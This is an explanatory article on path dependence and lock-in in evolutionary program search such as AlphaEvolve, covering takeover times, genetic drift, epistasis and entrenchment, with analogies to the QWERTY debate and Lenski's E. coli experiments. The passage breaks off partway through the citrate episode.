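# Path dependence in evolutionary AI: how early survivors constrain later systems

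## What is evolutionary AI, and what does it mean for its history to matter?

Evolutionary AI is a family of methods for finding computer programs, algorithms and software agents by imitating natural selection. An evolutionary search makes altered copies of existing candidates, scores them, keeps some and alters those in turn. People write the starting program and the scoring rule, but not the result, which descends from whichever candidates happened to survive.

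Since every candidate is an altered copy of an earlier one, the survivors of the first rounds supply the material for all later rounds. How much this constrains the end of the search is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because two runs of the same search can end in different places for several reasons, only some of which involve early choices. Economists faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s, when they asked why an old technical standard can outlive the conditions that produced it. Their debate brought the term "path dependence" to wide attention.

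### The evolutionary loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, shows the parts of the loop clearly. Google now uses it in designing its machine-learning chips and in its databases (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2026). Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to apply it to problems such as warehouse routing or demand forecasting (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

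A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numerical scores. The starting program can be crude, but it has to work. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out incomplete or non-functional code, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use the system, describes the typical starting program as naive and unoptimized.

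The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied recursively. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs fewer, starting from a standard program that searches for such methods by gradual numerical adjustment. Their evaluator ran each candidate program with several random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance events) and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the share of seeds that reached it.

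From there the system repeats one cycle. It keeps a population of programs in a database, draws one as the parent, and draws a few others as inspiration. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a large language model, a system that generates text and code. The model proposes a mutation, which replaces a passage of the parent's code with new code. Older evolutionary searches used random edits for this step. The system applies the mutation to create a child program, and the evaluator scores it, often in stages, so that a child that fails the small early tests isn't run on the large ones. The child keeps all the parent's code that the mutation didn't replace, and this copying corresponds to inheritance in biology.

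Accounts of the selection step differ. The pseudocode in Novikov and colleagues' paper adds every scored child program to the database, although the accompanying text mentions only promising ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes returning only top-ranked correct programs to the database. This difference affects the search because a program that never enters the database can never become a parent.

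In the matrix problem, the cycle eventually produced a program that found a recipe with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. The program differed from its starting point in how it chose initial values, what it penalized and how it adjusted its numbers. Novikov and colleagues count 15 mutations behind these changes. A chain of parents and offspring like this one is called a lineage. Each ancestor had to survive long enough for the system to select it as a parent, so if an early one had been dropped, the search would have continued from other programs.

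Users mark the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays fixed as a skeleton around them. Every descendant inherits this skeleton unchanged and is constrained by the choices its author made.

### Fitness landscapes and local optima

Biologists and computer scientists picture such a search as a walk over a fitness landscape, which maps every possible candidate to its fitness, the score on which selection acts. Two candidates are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. High scores are hills, and a search that always moves to a better neighbour goes uphill.

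*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea behind evolutionary AI with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines called edges. The task is to place as many edges as possible among 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four edges. A simple search adds or removes one edge at a time and scores each graph by its number of edges, minus a penalty for forbidden loops. Fifty points make 1,225 pairs, so 1,225 other graphs are one step away from any given graph. The best graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 edges.

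A search can get stuck far below that. One example is the star, a graph whose only edges connect one central point to each of the other 49. If the penalty always outweighs the edges gained, adding an edge lowers the score, because it links two outer points and so closes a triangle with the centre. Removing an edge lowers it too. The star, with its 49 edges, is therefore a local optimum, meaning that no single mutation improves it. The nearest better graph has 50 edges and is five changes away. Reaching it means detaching two outer points from the centre, attaching each to a different outer point, and connecting the detached points to each other. The score drops to 48 along the way, so a search that accepts only improvements stays at the star.

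Whether the star is a trap also depends on the mutation operator, the procedure that produces the changed copies. If one mutation could move an edge, the star would have neighbours that also score 49, and a search that accepts ties could reach the 50-edge graph in three mutations. This would change which graphs are neighbours, but not the graphs themselves or their scores.

AlphaEvolve changes the neighbourhood much more drastically, since it searches among programs that build or look for graphs rather than among the graphs themselves. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this may steer a search away from poor local optima, because many excellent mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the countless messy graphs that are only locally best may not correspond to any simple program. They do not test this directly. They also found that the system does best where the score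 is smooth enough to improve step by step and sometimes struggles elsewhere. On some of their 67 problems, it fell short of the best known construction.

In their standard method for finding constructions, the landscape can change during a run. Each candidate is a search program with a fixed time allowance, and it starts from the best object that any earlier candidate has found, so its score depends partly on what came before it. A program that makes broad, rough improvements may do well early in a run and poorly at the end, when only fine adjustments are left to make. The earlier part of the run therefore affects both which parents are available and the test their offspring face.

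### Three claims about history

The claim that history matters in an evolutionary search can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim, which few people dispute, is that runs differ by chance. Mutations and the choice of parents are both partly random, so two runs from the same starting program can end with different results. Georgiev and colleagues note that this randomness makes their results harder to reproduce, and they averaged up to 100 runs for a single setting when they measured the system's speed. They also made use of the variation. On one of the easier problems, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to make many runs with a small, inexpensive language model.

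Path dependence is the claim that an earlier state of a run changes the odds of later outcomes. Suppose that 100 runs from one starting program end with either program A or program B, 50 runs each. That split alone shows only chance variation. Suppose also that in 50 of the runs, the population had adopted a certain data structure by the tenth round. If 45 of those runs ended with A, compared with only 5 of the other 50, the state at round ten was correlated with the outcome. If both groups split evenly between A and B, the outcome was decided later or by something unrelated to the data structure. Path dependence is always relative to some moment in the run, so a claim that doesn't specify the moment is hard to check. Even the 45-to-5 result wouldn't show whether the data structure caused the outcome or was only correlated with it, which is why experimenters restart evolution from saved points.

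Lock-in is the most demanding of the three. It requires path dependence and also that the run cannot leave an inferior result within its budget. If A and B in the example score equally well, the search is path-dependent but not locked in, because neither result is inferior. If A scores worse but runs regularly move from A to B given a little more time, the search is delayed but not locked in.

Philosophers of biology have drawn some of the same distinctions. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected a different outcome. John Beatty pointed out in 2006 that Gould had conflated two ideas: that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and that outcomes depend causally on particular earlier events. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, objects that an outcome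 can depend on an earlier event and still be inevitable. If that event was nearly certain to happen, the outcome was nearly certain too. Wong proposes treating contingency as a probability strictly between zero and one, and stating the range of scenarios over which it holds.

A claim about whether history matters in evolutionary search is more useful if it states which histories were compared. If a thousand runs from one starting program all reach the same result, chance had little influence on that result. The starting program may still have determined it, but testing that requires runs from other starting programs.

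### Keyboards, increasing returns and a rebuttal

The economic historian Douglas Puffert defines path dependence in economics as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes rather than simply on current conditions. Its most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that the layout was designed partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that the machines that jammed soon disappeared but the layout stayed in use. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, new typists learned the layout that offices had, and later rivals such as the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s could not displace QWERTY.

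W. Brian Arthur generalized the idea in 1989 with a model of increasing returns, in which a technique becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In one version, everyone has the same preferences and chooses between technique A, which is better at first, and technique B, which improves faster.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff of B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

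The first adopter chooses technique A, which has a payoff of 10, over technique B, which has a payoff of 4. That choice raises A's payoff and leaves B's unchanged, so every later adopter also chooses A. By the ninetieth adoption, A's payoff is 19, while B's would be 31 with as many users, even though each adopter chose the technique with the higher payoff at the time.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized both the keyboard example and the model. In 1990 they showed that the evidence for the Dvorak layout's great superiority came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. In 1995 they argued against the model on the grounds that people look ahead. The owner of technique B, for example, could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the loss later. If nobody finds such a remedy worth its cost, they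 held, the apparently inferior outcome is the most efficient one available. The persistence of a standard therefore does not show that it is inferior.

The defenders replied that this missed their point. David called the category of avoidable inefficiency incoherent, and Puffert, who took the defenders' side, stressed that people usually cannot foresee which technique will turn out better. He considers the early history of QWERTY unsettled because neither side has documented how much typing instruction the manufacturers themselves provided.

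The objection about foresight is weaker for an evolutionary search than for a market. Selection acts on the present score, so it treats a candidate that scores 4 today and would score 31 after twenty more mutations the same as one that will never exceed 4. No owner subsidizes the promising candidate's early losses. Arthur's model of adopters fairly describes selection that keeps only the top scorers. The person running the search may have foresight, though, and can change the scoring or the rules for keeping candidates.

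The objection about inferiority applies fully to evolutionary AI. The best known method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices uses 23 multiplications. AlphaEvolve matched that number but did not improve on it, and Novikov and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true minimum. The search may be stuck, or it may already have found the minimum. Calling a result locked in requires a better candidate to compare it with, and some reason to think that the run could have reached that candidate by another route with a similar amount of computation.

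### Unlimited time and finite budgets

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Günter Rudolph proved that an evolutionary search over a finite set of candidates finds the global optimum with probability one, given unlimited time, if it always keeps the best candidate it has found and its mutations can turn any candidate into any other. This result seems at first to leave no room for lock-in. Rudolph also showed that the standard genetic algorithm of the time, which could lose its best candidate, does not converge in this sense.

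Let δ be the smallest chance, over all states the search could be in, that the next step produces the optimum. If mutation can reach any candidate from any state in one step, δ is greater than zero. The probability that the search has not found the optimum after t steps is then at most (1 − δ)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, wherever the search began and whatever path it took. The search never discards its best candidate, so it keeps the optimum once it finds it. In the limit, early history therefore has no effect on the best score, although it may still influence which candidate the run holds if several tie for first place.

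Much then depends on the size of δ. Suppose candidates are strings of 100 binary digits and mutation flips each digit independently with probability 1/100. Any string can become any other in one step, so the theorem applies. But if the optimum differs from the current string in all 100 digits, the chance of reaching it in one step is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Local optima make even short distances slow to cross. If the nearest improvement requires three particular digits to flip at once while the rest stay the same, each offspring has about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of reaching it.

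Real runs are far shorter than that. In one of the larger examples that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give, the payments company Klarna had AlphaEvolve explore nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. A search with 6,000 offspring would cross the three-digit gap about once in 440 runs. AlphaEvolve's mutations are nothing like random flips of digits, though. Its skeleton is also fixed, so it could never reach a program with a different one, and the theorem could at best cover the programs that share the skeleton.

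For a search that meets Rudolph's conditions, claims of path dependence in the best score and of lock-in therefore apply only to finite budgets, and they need to state the budget. The search with the three-digit gap is locked in for practical purposes at 6,000 offspring, but it would almost certainly have escaped by 10 million.

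## Why do the first survivors count for so much?

The search with the three-digit gap got stuck because its whole population was on the wrong side of the gap. Populations often converge like this. A run may begin with hundreds of different candidates, but copying soon replaces most of them with the descendants of a few, and eventually of one. Every new program is then a variation on that ancestor. The harm depends on how quickly this happens and on whether the lines that died out could have reached something the surviving line cannot.

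### How one candidate takes over

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb worked out how fast copies of the best candidate fill a population. They left out mutation so that only selection changes the population. Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best candidate make up the whole population, starting from one copy.

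A common way to choose survivors is tournament selection. The search draws s candidates at random, copies the best of them into the next generation, and repeats this until the next generation is full. Goldberg and Deb's derivation follows the losers. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament produces another such candidate only if all s entrants come from that group, which has probability Q^s. The share in the next generation is therefore Q^s, and the share P of the best candidate's copies follows

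P(t+1) = 1 − (1 − P(t))^s

In a population of 500, a single copy of the best candidate makes up 0.2% of the total. Large tournaments bring that share close to 100% in four generations, while with tournaments of two it is still small by then.

| Generation | Share with tournaments of 7 | Share with tournaments of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.6% |
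| 4 | 99% | 3.2% |

The same reasoning gives a formula for the takeover time. After t generations, Q equals (1 − 1/N)^(s^t), where N is the size of the population. Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when only one candidate in N is not a copy, so Q = 1/N. This happens when s^t is about N ln N, and taking logarithms gives

t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

For 500 candidates, the formula gives about 4 generations with tournaments of seven and about 12 with tournaments of two. Because the formula depends on N only through its logarithm, a bigger population delays takeover only a little. With 500,000 candidates and tournaments of seven, takeover needs only about 8 generations.

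Tournament selection depends only on rank. A program that scores 1.001 beats one that scores 1.000 as surely as a program that scores 100 would, so a trivial early lead spreads as fast as a large one. In proportionate selection, by contrast, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so the best candidate's advantage shrinks once the weak candidates have gone and the remaining rivals score nearly as well. If 500 scores start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula predicts that the best candidate will need about 3,100 generations to take over the population.

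Deleting the worst candidates is also a strong form of selection, so a search can converge quickly even if it chooses parents without regard to score. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, an algorithm that adds one child at a time and removes the lowest scorer to make room. In a population of 500 with parents chosen this way, copies of the best candidate would multiply by about 2.7 every 500 births and fill the population after about 3,000.

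In a real run, mutation keeps altering the copies as they spread, so the population becomes one family but never fully uniform. Goldberg and Deb suggest using the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a run can go before it explores mainly through mutation.

### What chance does without any help from selection

One candidate's descendants would eventually fill the population even if all candidates were equally good. The cause is genetic drift, the biologists' term for change in a population's make-up that comes only from chance. Some members happen to leave several copies and others none, and a line that has died out cannot return. By symmetry, each of N equally good candidates has a 1/N chance of becoming the ancestor of all. In the standard model, where each member of the next generation copies a parent drawn at random, the process takes about 2N generations.

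Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured the effect of chance in selection by giving every candidate the same score and switching off all other operators. The candidates were random strings of 100 binary digits, and each setting was run 100 times. With proportionate selection, which amounts to random drawing when all scores are equal, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, close to the theoretical value of twice the population size. In each generation, about 37% of the population left no copy.

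The strength of drift depends on how the search selects parents. Gulayeva and colleagues tested one procedure that spaces its draws evenly, so that when all candidates are equally good, each receives exactly one copy. Its populations had not become uniform when the experiment stopped after 100,000 generations. Another procedure entered each candidate in exactly two tournaments. With it, a population of 100 ten-digit strings took about 396 generations to become uniform, compared with about 175 under ordinary proportionate selection.

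Drift is much slower than selection. It would take about 1,000 generations for everyone in a population of 500 to descend from one member by chance, but only four with tournaments of seven. Drift matters more when the population is small or when the score doesn't distinguish between candidates. For instance, if the score is the number of tests a program passes, many different programs may tie, and chance then determines which ones the search develops further.

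Chance also eliminates candidates that are better than the rest. In 1927 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the probability, x, that the line of a single new variant survives in a large population, if the variant leaves 1 + a offspring on average and the other members leave one each. The variant's line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, then 1 − x = e^(−(1+a)x). For small a, the solution is about 2a. An advantage of 5% gives a survival probability of 9.4%, so the better variant disappears about nine times in ten.

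Haldane's advantage is measured in offspring, and a 5% better score produces 5% more offspring only under something like proportionate selection. Tournaments give the top candidate a larger advantage. In tournaments of two, the best candidate leaves about two copies on average but still has a 13.5% chance of missing every draw in the first generation. Tournaments of seven reduce this chance to about 0.1%, and searches that always carry the best candidate over unchanged eliminate it. That protection covers only the top scorer, so a promising second-best can still be lost, and the lines that survive the first rounds are not necessarily the best ones that arose.

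### What a winner carries with it

A program is copied whole, whether it wins by merit or by luck. If it wins because of a better scoring formula, its copies also inherit its data structure, its constants and its small mistakes. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral or harmful feature spreads because it is in the same candidate as a useful one. They say a feature has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

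Goldberg and Deb found that hitchhiking causes errors even on easy problems. Suppose a program has two digits, and setting the first to 1 adds 10 points while setting the second to 1 adds 1 point. The best program is 11. If the population contains 10 and 01 but not yet 11, program 10 wins every comparison and the second digit becomes fixed at 0. Features with large effects tend to settle first, and the better version of a feature with a small effect may disappear before it can make a difference.

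Crossover builds a child from parts of two parents, so it can separate a useful feature from harmful ones, but only if the candidate carrying that feature survives long enough to become a parent. Benecke (2026), in *Exploring the Population Dynamics of Evolutionary Algorithms using Gene Heritage*, tested this on mathematical functions with known best solutions, where each candidate was a list of numbers. Benecke placed one prepared candidate among 39 random ones, gave it up to three quarters of the numbers in the best solution, and made the rest bad enough to hold its total score at a chosen level. When the prepared candidate had the best score in the population, having more of the ideal numbers generally improved the final result. When its score was average or worse, the benefit shrank, and on two of the three functions it largely disappeared. Benecke's explanation is that such candidates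 rarely survived selection, but their bad numbers may also have spoiled the offspring they did have.

Mutation can restore what a population has lost. A single lost digit comes back fairly soon, but the wait is very long when several digits have to return together, as with the three-digit gap. Goldberg and Deb point out that the wait grows exponentially with the number of digits.

### When the order of changes matters

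If the value of each change doesn't depend on the others, losing a lineage only delays the run. In the two-digit example, program 10 can still gain its missing point whenever mutation flips the second digit, and that flip is worth as much as it was at the start. The same is true if the second digit flips first, so all runs move towards the same optimum.

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on the other changes already present. In its mild form, only the size of the effect varies, so an edit might add 5 points to one program and 2 to another. This changes how fast programs improve, but an edit that helps one still helps every other. In sign epistasis, the same edit improves one program and damages another. A line that has died out may therefore have been the only one in which an important edit would have helped.

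Three optional changes to a program are enough to show why early survivors matter so much. The first adds a cache, which stores earlier results so that the program doesn't have to recompute them. The second reorganizes the program's data, and the third adds a faster algorithm that relies on the new layout. Each version of the program is written as three digits, one per change, with 1 if the change is present and 0 if it is absent. Two versions are neighbours if they differ in one digit.

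| Program | Score | Neighbours with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.0 | 100, 010 |
| 100 | 1.2 | none |
| 010 | 1.1 | 011 |
| 001 | 0.9 | 000, 101, 011 |
| 110 | 1.0 | 100, 010, 111 |
| 101 | 1.1 | 100, 111 |
| 111 | 1.3 | 011 |
| 011 | 1.6 | none |

From 000, the best first step is to add the cache, which raises the score to 1.2. But the cache was built for the old layout, so reorganizing the data next lowers the score to 1.0, and adding the new algorithm instead lowers it to 1.1. Program 100 is therefore a local optimum. Reorganizing the data first raises the score only to 1.1, but adding the new algorithm then raises it to 1.6. The reorganization raises the score by 0.1 without the cache but lowers it by 0.2 with it.

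A search that always takes the best available neighbour goes to 100 every time. Proportionate selection is path-dependent, because chance affects which variant spreads first. Suppose that mutation produces 100 and 010 equally often, and that mutations are rare enough for one useful variant to spread through the whole population before the next appears. Haldane's full equation gives 100 a 31% chance of survival and 010 an 18% chance. His approximation gives 40% and 20%, which is too high for advantages this large. Program 100 would therefore take over first in about 64% of runs. Program 010 would take over first in the other 36%, and those runs would go on to reach 1.6.

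Leaving 100 lowers the score at first. The easiest route adds the new algorithm, for a score of 1.1, then the new layout, for 1.3, and finally removes the cache, for 1.6. Program 101 therefore has to survive among better rivals until a second mutation arrives. Under proportionate selection, a lone 101 in a population of 100s leaves 11 copies for every 12 left by a rival. On average, its line includes 12 programs before it dies out, and any of them might acquire the second change. With tournaments of seven in a population of 500, program 101 can win only if it is drawn for all seven places, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹. In practice, the search would then have to make two changes at once to get from 100 to 111.

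Strong selection therefore settles the first choice sooner and makes it harder to reverse. Using it isn't always a mistake, though. If the cache were the first step towards 1.6 and the new layout were the dead end, the greedy search would succeed every time and the less consistent search would fail in about a third of its runs. The example shows that a small amount of epistasis can make the outcome depend on the order of changes. Experiments are needed to find out how often real programs have this structure. Archives and separate subpopulations address the problem by keeping programs like 010 available after 100 has pulled ahead.

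### Early code becomes costly to replace

In the same landscape, early choices also become more damaging to undo once later changes build on them. In program 010, undoing the new data layout lowers the score by 0.1 points, from 1.1 to 1.0. Once the new algorithm is in place, undoing the same layout lowers the score by 0.7, from 1.6 to 0.9, because the algorithm relies on it. This growing dependence is called entrenchment.

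Epistasis also leads to entrenchment. The algorithm could succeed only because the layout was already there, so the layout is now hard to remove. Such dependencies accumulate in a long lineage. Each of the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices had to work in a program that already contained the earlier ones. Selection tests new code as part of the existing program, so it favours code that fits that program, including its arbitrary features.

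An early choice need not be bad, or even important at the time, to become entrenched. Suppose that two programs score the same, one storing its data in a sorted list and the other in a table. Drift or hitchhiking eliminates the table. Over the next hundred mutations, the surviving line acquires a search routine, a rule for breaking ties and a shortcut for merging records, all of which assume that the data are sorted. Swapping in a table at the start would not have changed the score. After these mutations, the swap breaks all three features, so selection rejects it, even if a program designed around the table would have scored higher.

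In David's account of QWERTY and in Arthur's model, a technique becomes harder to displace as more people use it. In an evolving program, the same happens to a feature as more code depends on it, even if its merits don't change.

How strongly an early feature constrains later programs depends on how much a single mutation can change. If each mutation edits one passage, replacing the sorted list means passing through broken programs. A mutation that correctly rewrote the list and all three dependent routines together would avoid them. An entrenched feature can also be a good one, and in program 011 the layout is part of the best solution available.

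### How few individuals shape a run

If these mechanisms operate, most members of a population should leave little or no trace. Researchers have tested this by recording family trees, and Benecke's dissertation reviews their results. In the best-known study, Whitacre, Sarker and Pham (2009) measured how much each individual influenced later generations, using many combinations of operators on 13 problems. They reported that influence followed a power law, meaning that a few individuals had a very large effect and most had almost none. The pattern changed only when they added new individuals unrelated to the existing population or allowed individuals to mate only with near neighbours.

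The exact shape of the distribution is in doubt. Benecke reports that a 2019 replication with other problems and another algorithm did not find that the power law held generally. In 2022, Martins and Nascimento found it on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), but they used a more flexible formula that could also fit the earlier deviations. All three studies found that most individuals have negligible influence.

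Studies of genetic programming, which evolves programs usually represented as trees of operations, found even stronger concentration. McPhee and Hopper traced the origin of each piece of code in populations of 500. According to Benecke, they found that only about 1% of the original code survived to the end, that it came from fewer than seven of the 500 founders, and that the whole final generation had a single common ancestor in 90% of runs. A 2024 study of three genetic-programming algorithms found that between 1.7% and 8% of individuals had contributed code to the final generation. Collier and Wineberg studied a different kind of algorithm with a population of 200 and found that about 35% of the founders were ancestors of the best final candidate.

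These percentages measure different things. A family tree records which candidates were parents, but a child may keep nothing from one of its parents, so a count of ancestors can include founders whose code has vanished. Benecke's method labels every number in the first generation and copies the label whenever crossover copies the number, so researchers can count what survived. The main test used a standard mathematical function of ten variables, with 20 candidates, 75 generations and 31 repeats for each setting.

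In the runs that Benecke examined individually, about 30% of the founders still contributed numbers at the end, and most of the others had disappeared within the first ten generations. A good initial score helped, but in one population and setting the second-best founder had the most influence, and the best one had a lasting effect only occasionally. These results come from one function and a very small population, and Benecke presents them as a proof of concept.

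The choice of crossover operator had a much larger effect on how many founders contributed than the quality of the first generation did. Few contributed when crossover copied each number whole from one parent or the other, but about 14 of the 20 did in most settings when it blended the parents' numbers. The wider ancestry didn't produce better results. Lower scores are better on this function, and the searches that blended numbers ended with median scores between about 11 and 19, compared with about 2 to 9 for those that copied them whole.

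Random drift alone would leave a similarly small number of surviving founders, so a small number does not by itself show that selection kept good founders, or even that it determined which ones survived. If crossover copies numbers whole and mutation adds nothing, each of the ten positions in Benecke's candidates eventually traces back to one founder, and under pure chance that founder is a random pick from the 20. Ten random picks cover about eight different founders on average, or 40%, not far above the 30% that Benecke observed.

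Counts of surviving material can also understate a founder's influence. In one of Benecke's settings, mutation supplied more than 60% of the final numbers in one population and more than 85% in another, so little came directly from any founder. But each mutation had to succeed in a descendant of the founders. In the three-digit example, a later mutation might replace the new data layout with equivalent code. The founder that introduced the layout would then get no credit in a count, even though the 1.6-point algorithm could not have survived without it. The only way to measure that founder's effect would be to run the search again without it.

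## How can one tell whether history decided an outcome?

Researchers can easily repeat a computer search without one of its founders, but nobody can do the same with life on Earth, so Gould's replay remained a thought experiment. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he suggested starting it in the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old that preserves many body plans with no living descendants. He expected a different outcome because he thought natural selection sets only broad limits on what evolves and chance events settle the details. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, replied that lineages with very different pasts have often arrived at similar solutions, so evolution may take different routes to much the same end points.

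The dispute is partly about whether outcomes can be predicted. *Replaying evolution* (Blount, 2017) explains that if evolution is highly contingent, biologists can explain an outcome afterwards by reconstructing the events that led to it, but could not have predicted it. If contingency has little effect, the same conditions will keep producing roughly the same result.

Beatty found two ideas mixed together in Gould's argument, and they call for different experiments. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes both experiments. A parallel replay experiment starts several identical populations in identical conditions and compares where they end up. A historical difference experiment takes populations that have already diverged, puts them in the same conditions and records whether they become more alike. For an evolutionary search, the parallel design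 means making many runs from one starting program with different random seeds, and the historical design means starting new runs from the results of different earlier ones.

### Adaptation, chance and history

The best-known laboratory study of evolution can be used for both designs. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless marker. Every day, laboratory staff move 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a small supply of glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, the staff freeze samples that can be revived years later.

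The twelve populations evolved in largely similar ways. All of them became much fitter, grew faster on glucose and developed larger cells. The same genes often mutated in several populations, although rarely at exactly the same place. The populations differed far more on sugars they had not been living on. After 2,000 generations, their gains on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much as their gains on glucose.

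In *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) took one clone from each of twelve populations, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. Their design separates three contributions to the outcome. Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations. Chance is the spread among populations with the same founder, which can differ only because of what happened after the split. History is the spread between groups with different founders, beyond what chance would produce.

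In an invented example, programs A, B and C come from three earlier runs and score 10, 20 and 30 on a new task. An experimenter evolves three copies of each on that task, and the table gives two possible outcomes for the nine runs.

| Founder | Score before | Scores after, if history persists | Scores after, if selection erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 38, 40, 42 | 45, 50, 55 |
| B | 20 | 48, 50, 52 | 46, 50, 54 |
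| C | 30 | 58, 60, 62 | 47, 50, 53 |

The average rises from 20 to 50 in both cases, so adaptation contributes 30 points either way. If history persists, the families average 40, 50 and 60, keeping the founders' ten-point gaps, while copies of the same founder differ by only a few points. If selection erases history, every family averages 50, and knowing a program's founder no longer helps to predict its score. Averages of three runs would differ slightly by chance even if ancestry had no effect, so the variance due to history is the variance of the family averages minus a third of the variance within families. When history persists, its standard deviation is almost 10 points, compared with 2 for chance. When selection erases history, the standard deviations are zero for history and about 4 for chance.

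What counts as history depends on when the measurement begins. The differences between A, B and C may have arisen entirely by chance in the earlier runs, but they count as history once the new experiment starts from them.

On maltose, selection largely erased the founders' initial differences in fitness, and adaptation came to outweigh both chance and history. Cell size, which was less closely tied to fitness, still varied with ancestry and chance.

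Other researchers have repeated the design with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes how an organism in Avida, the most widely used system, copies its instructions one by one into a new region of memory. Copying errors replace an instruction with a random one, and the organisms compete for memory space and processor time. Experimenters can reward particular computations with extra processor time, so organisms that perform them reproduce faster.

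Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, moved populations that had adapted to one set of rewards into an environment with another. When the two environments were very different, adaptation dominated and history mattered less. When they were similar, adaptation was slower and history mattered more. In both cases, the populations soon lost computations that no longer earned a reward. Populations that had evolved few computations in the old environment could not acquire them in the new one, so selection did not overcome every kind of poor start.

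Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the Footprint of History Shapes the Evolution of Digital Organisms*, also varied how much history the populations had. They evolved ten populations from one ancestor, then restarted each in two new environments from an early, a middle and a late point in its past. The first environment rewarded some of the same traits as the old one, and the second favoured different traits. In the first, history mattered as much as adaptation to the final fitness of the populations with the longest past. In the second, adaptation overwhelmed the effect of even the longest history. Genome length, which was under weak selection, depended mainly on chance and history in both environments.

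In digital organisms, selection erased history most thoroughly when it was strong and the new task had little in common with the old one. Most evolutionary searches for programs keep the same scoring rule throughout. If the pattern carries over, early history should matter most in these searches, because whatever the first survivors contributed continues to count toward the score.

The answer also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016), Plucain, Suau and colleagues kept 16 populations of *E. coli* for 1,000 generations in four environments, four populations in each, then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. Populations from an environment with acetate gained the most fitness in the second half, although those from two of the other environments had started it with similar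 fitness. But the past environment had no detectable influence on which genes mutated in the second half. This finding is less secure than the one about fitness, because only five genes or groups of genes mutated repeatedly in that half, and a comparison of so few could easily miss a moderate effect. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports the reverse in a virus, where history affected the genes but not the traits.

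Populations usually agree most closely in overall fitness, less in the traits behind it and least in their mutations, according to the review by Blount, Lenski and Losos. The review also concludes that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less so as lineages accumulate differences. Wong pointed out that repeated outcomes can still depend on earlier events. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both repetition and contingency in the same bacteria, using "contingency" for mutations that are beneficial only if certain others came first.

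### The citrate experiment

The designs above measure how strongly the past affects a group of populations, but they don't identify when one population's prospects changed. Lenski's frozen samples made it possible to look for that moment after one of the twelve populations evolved a new ability.

The bacteria live in a liquid with about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, a leftover from a recipe published in 1950. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell, but it cannot bring citrate in when oxygen is present. A population that evolved a way to do so would have a large food supply to itself. None did for more than 30,000 generations, although each population had gone through billions of mutations, enough for almost every possible change of a single DNA letter to occur many times.

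In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy, a sign of too many bacteria. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria had descended from Lenski's original strain and could live on citrate.

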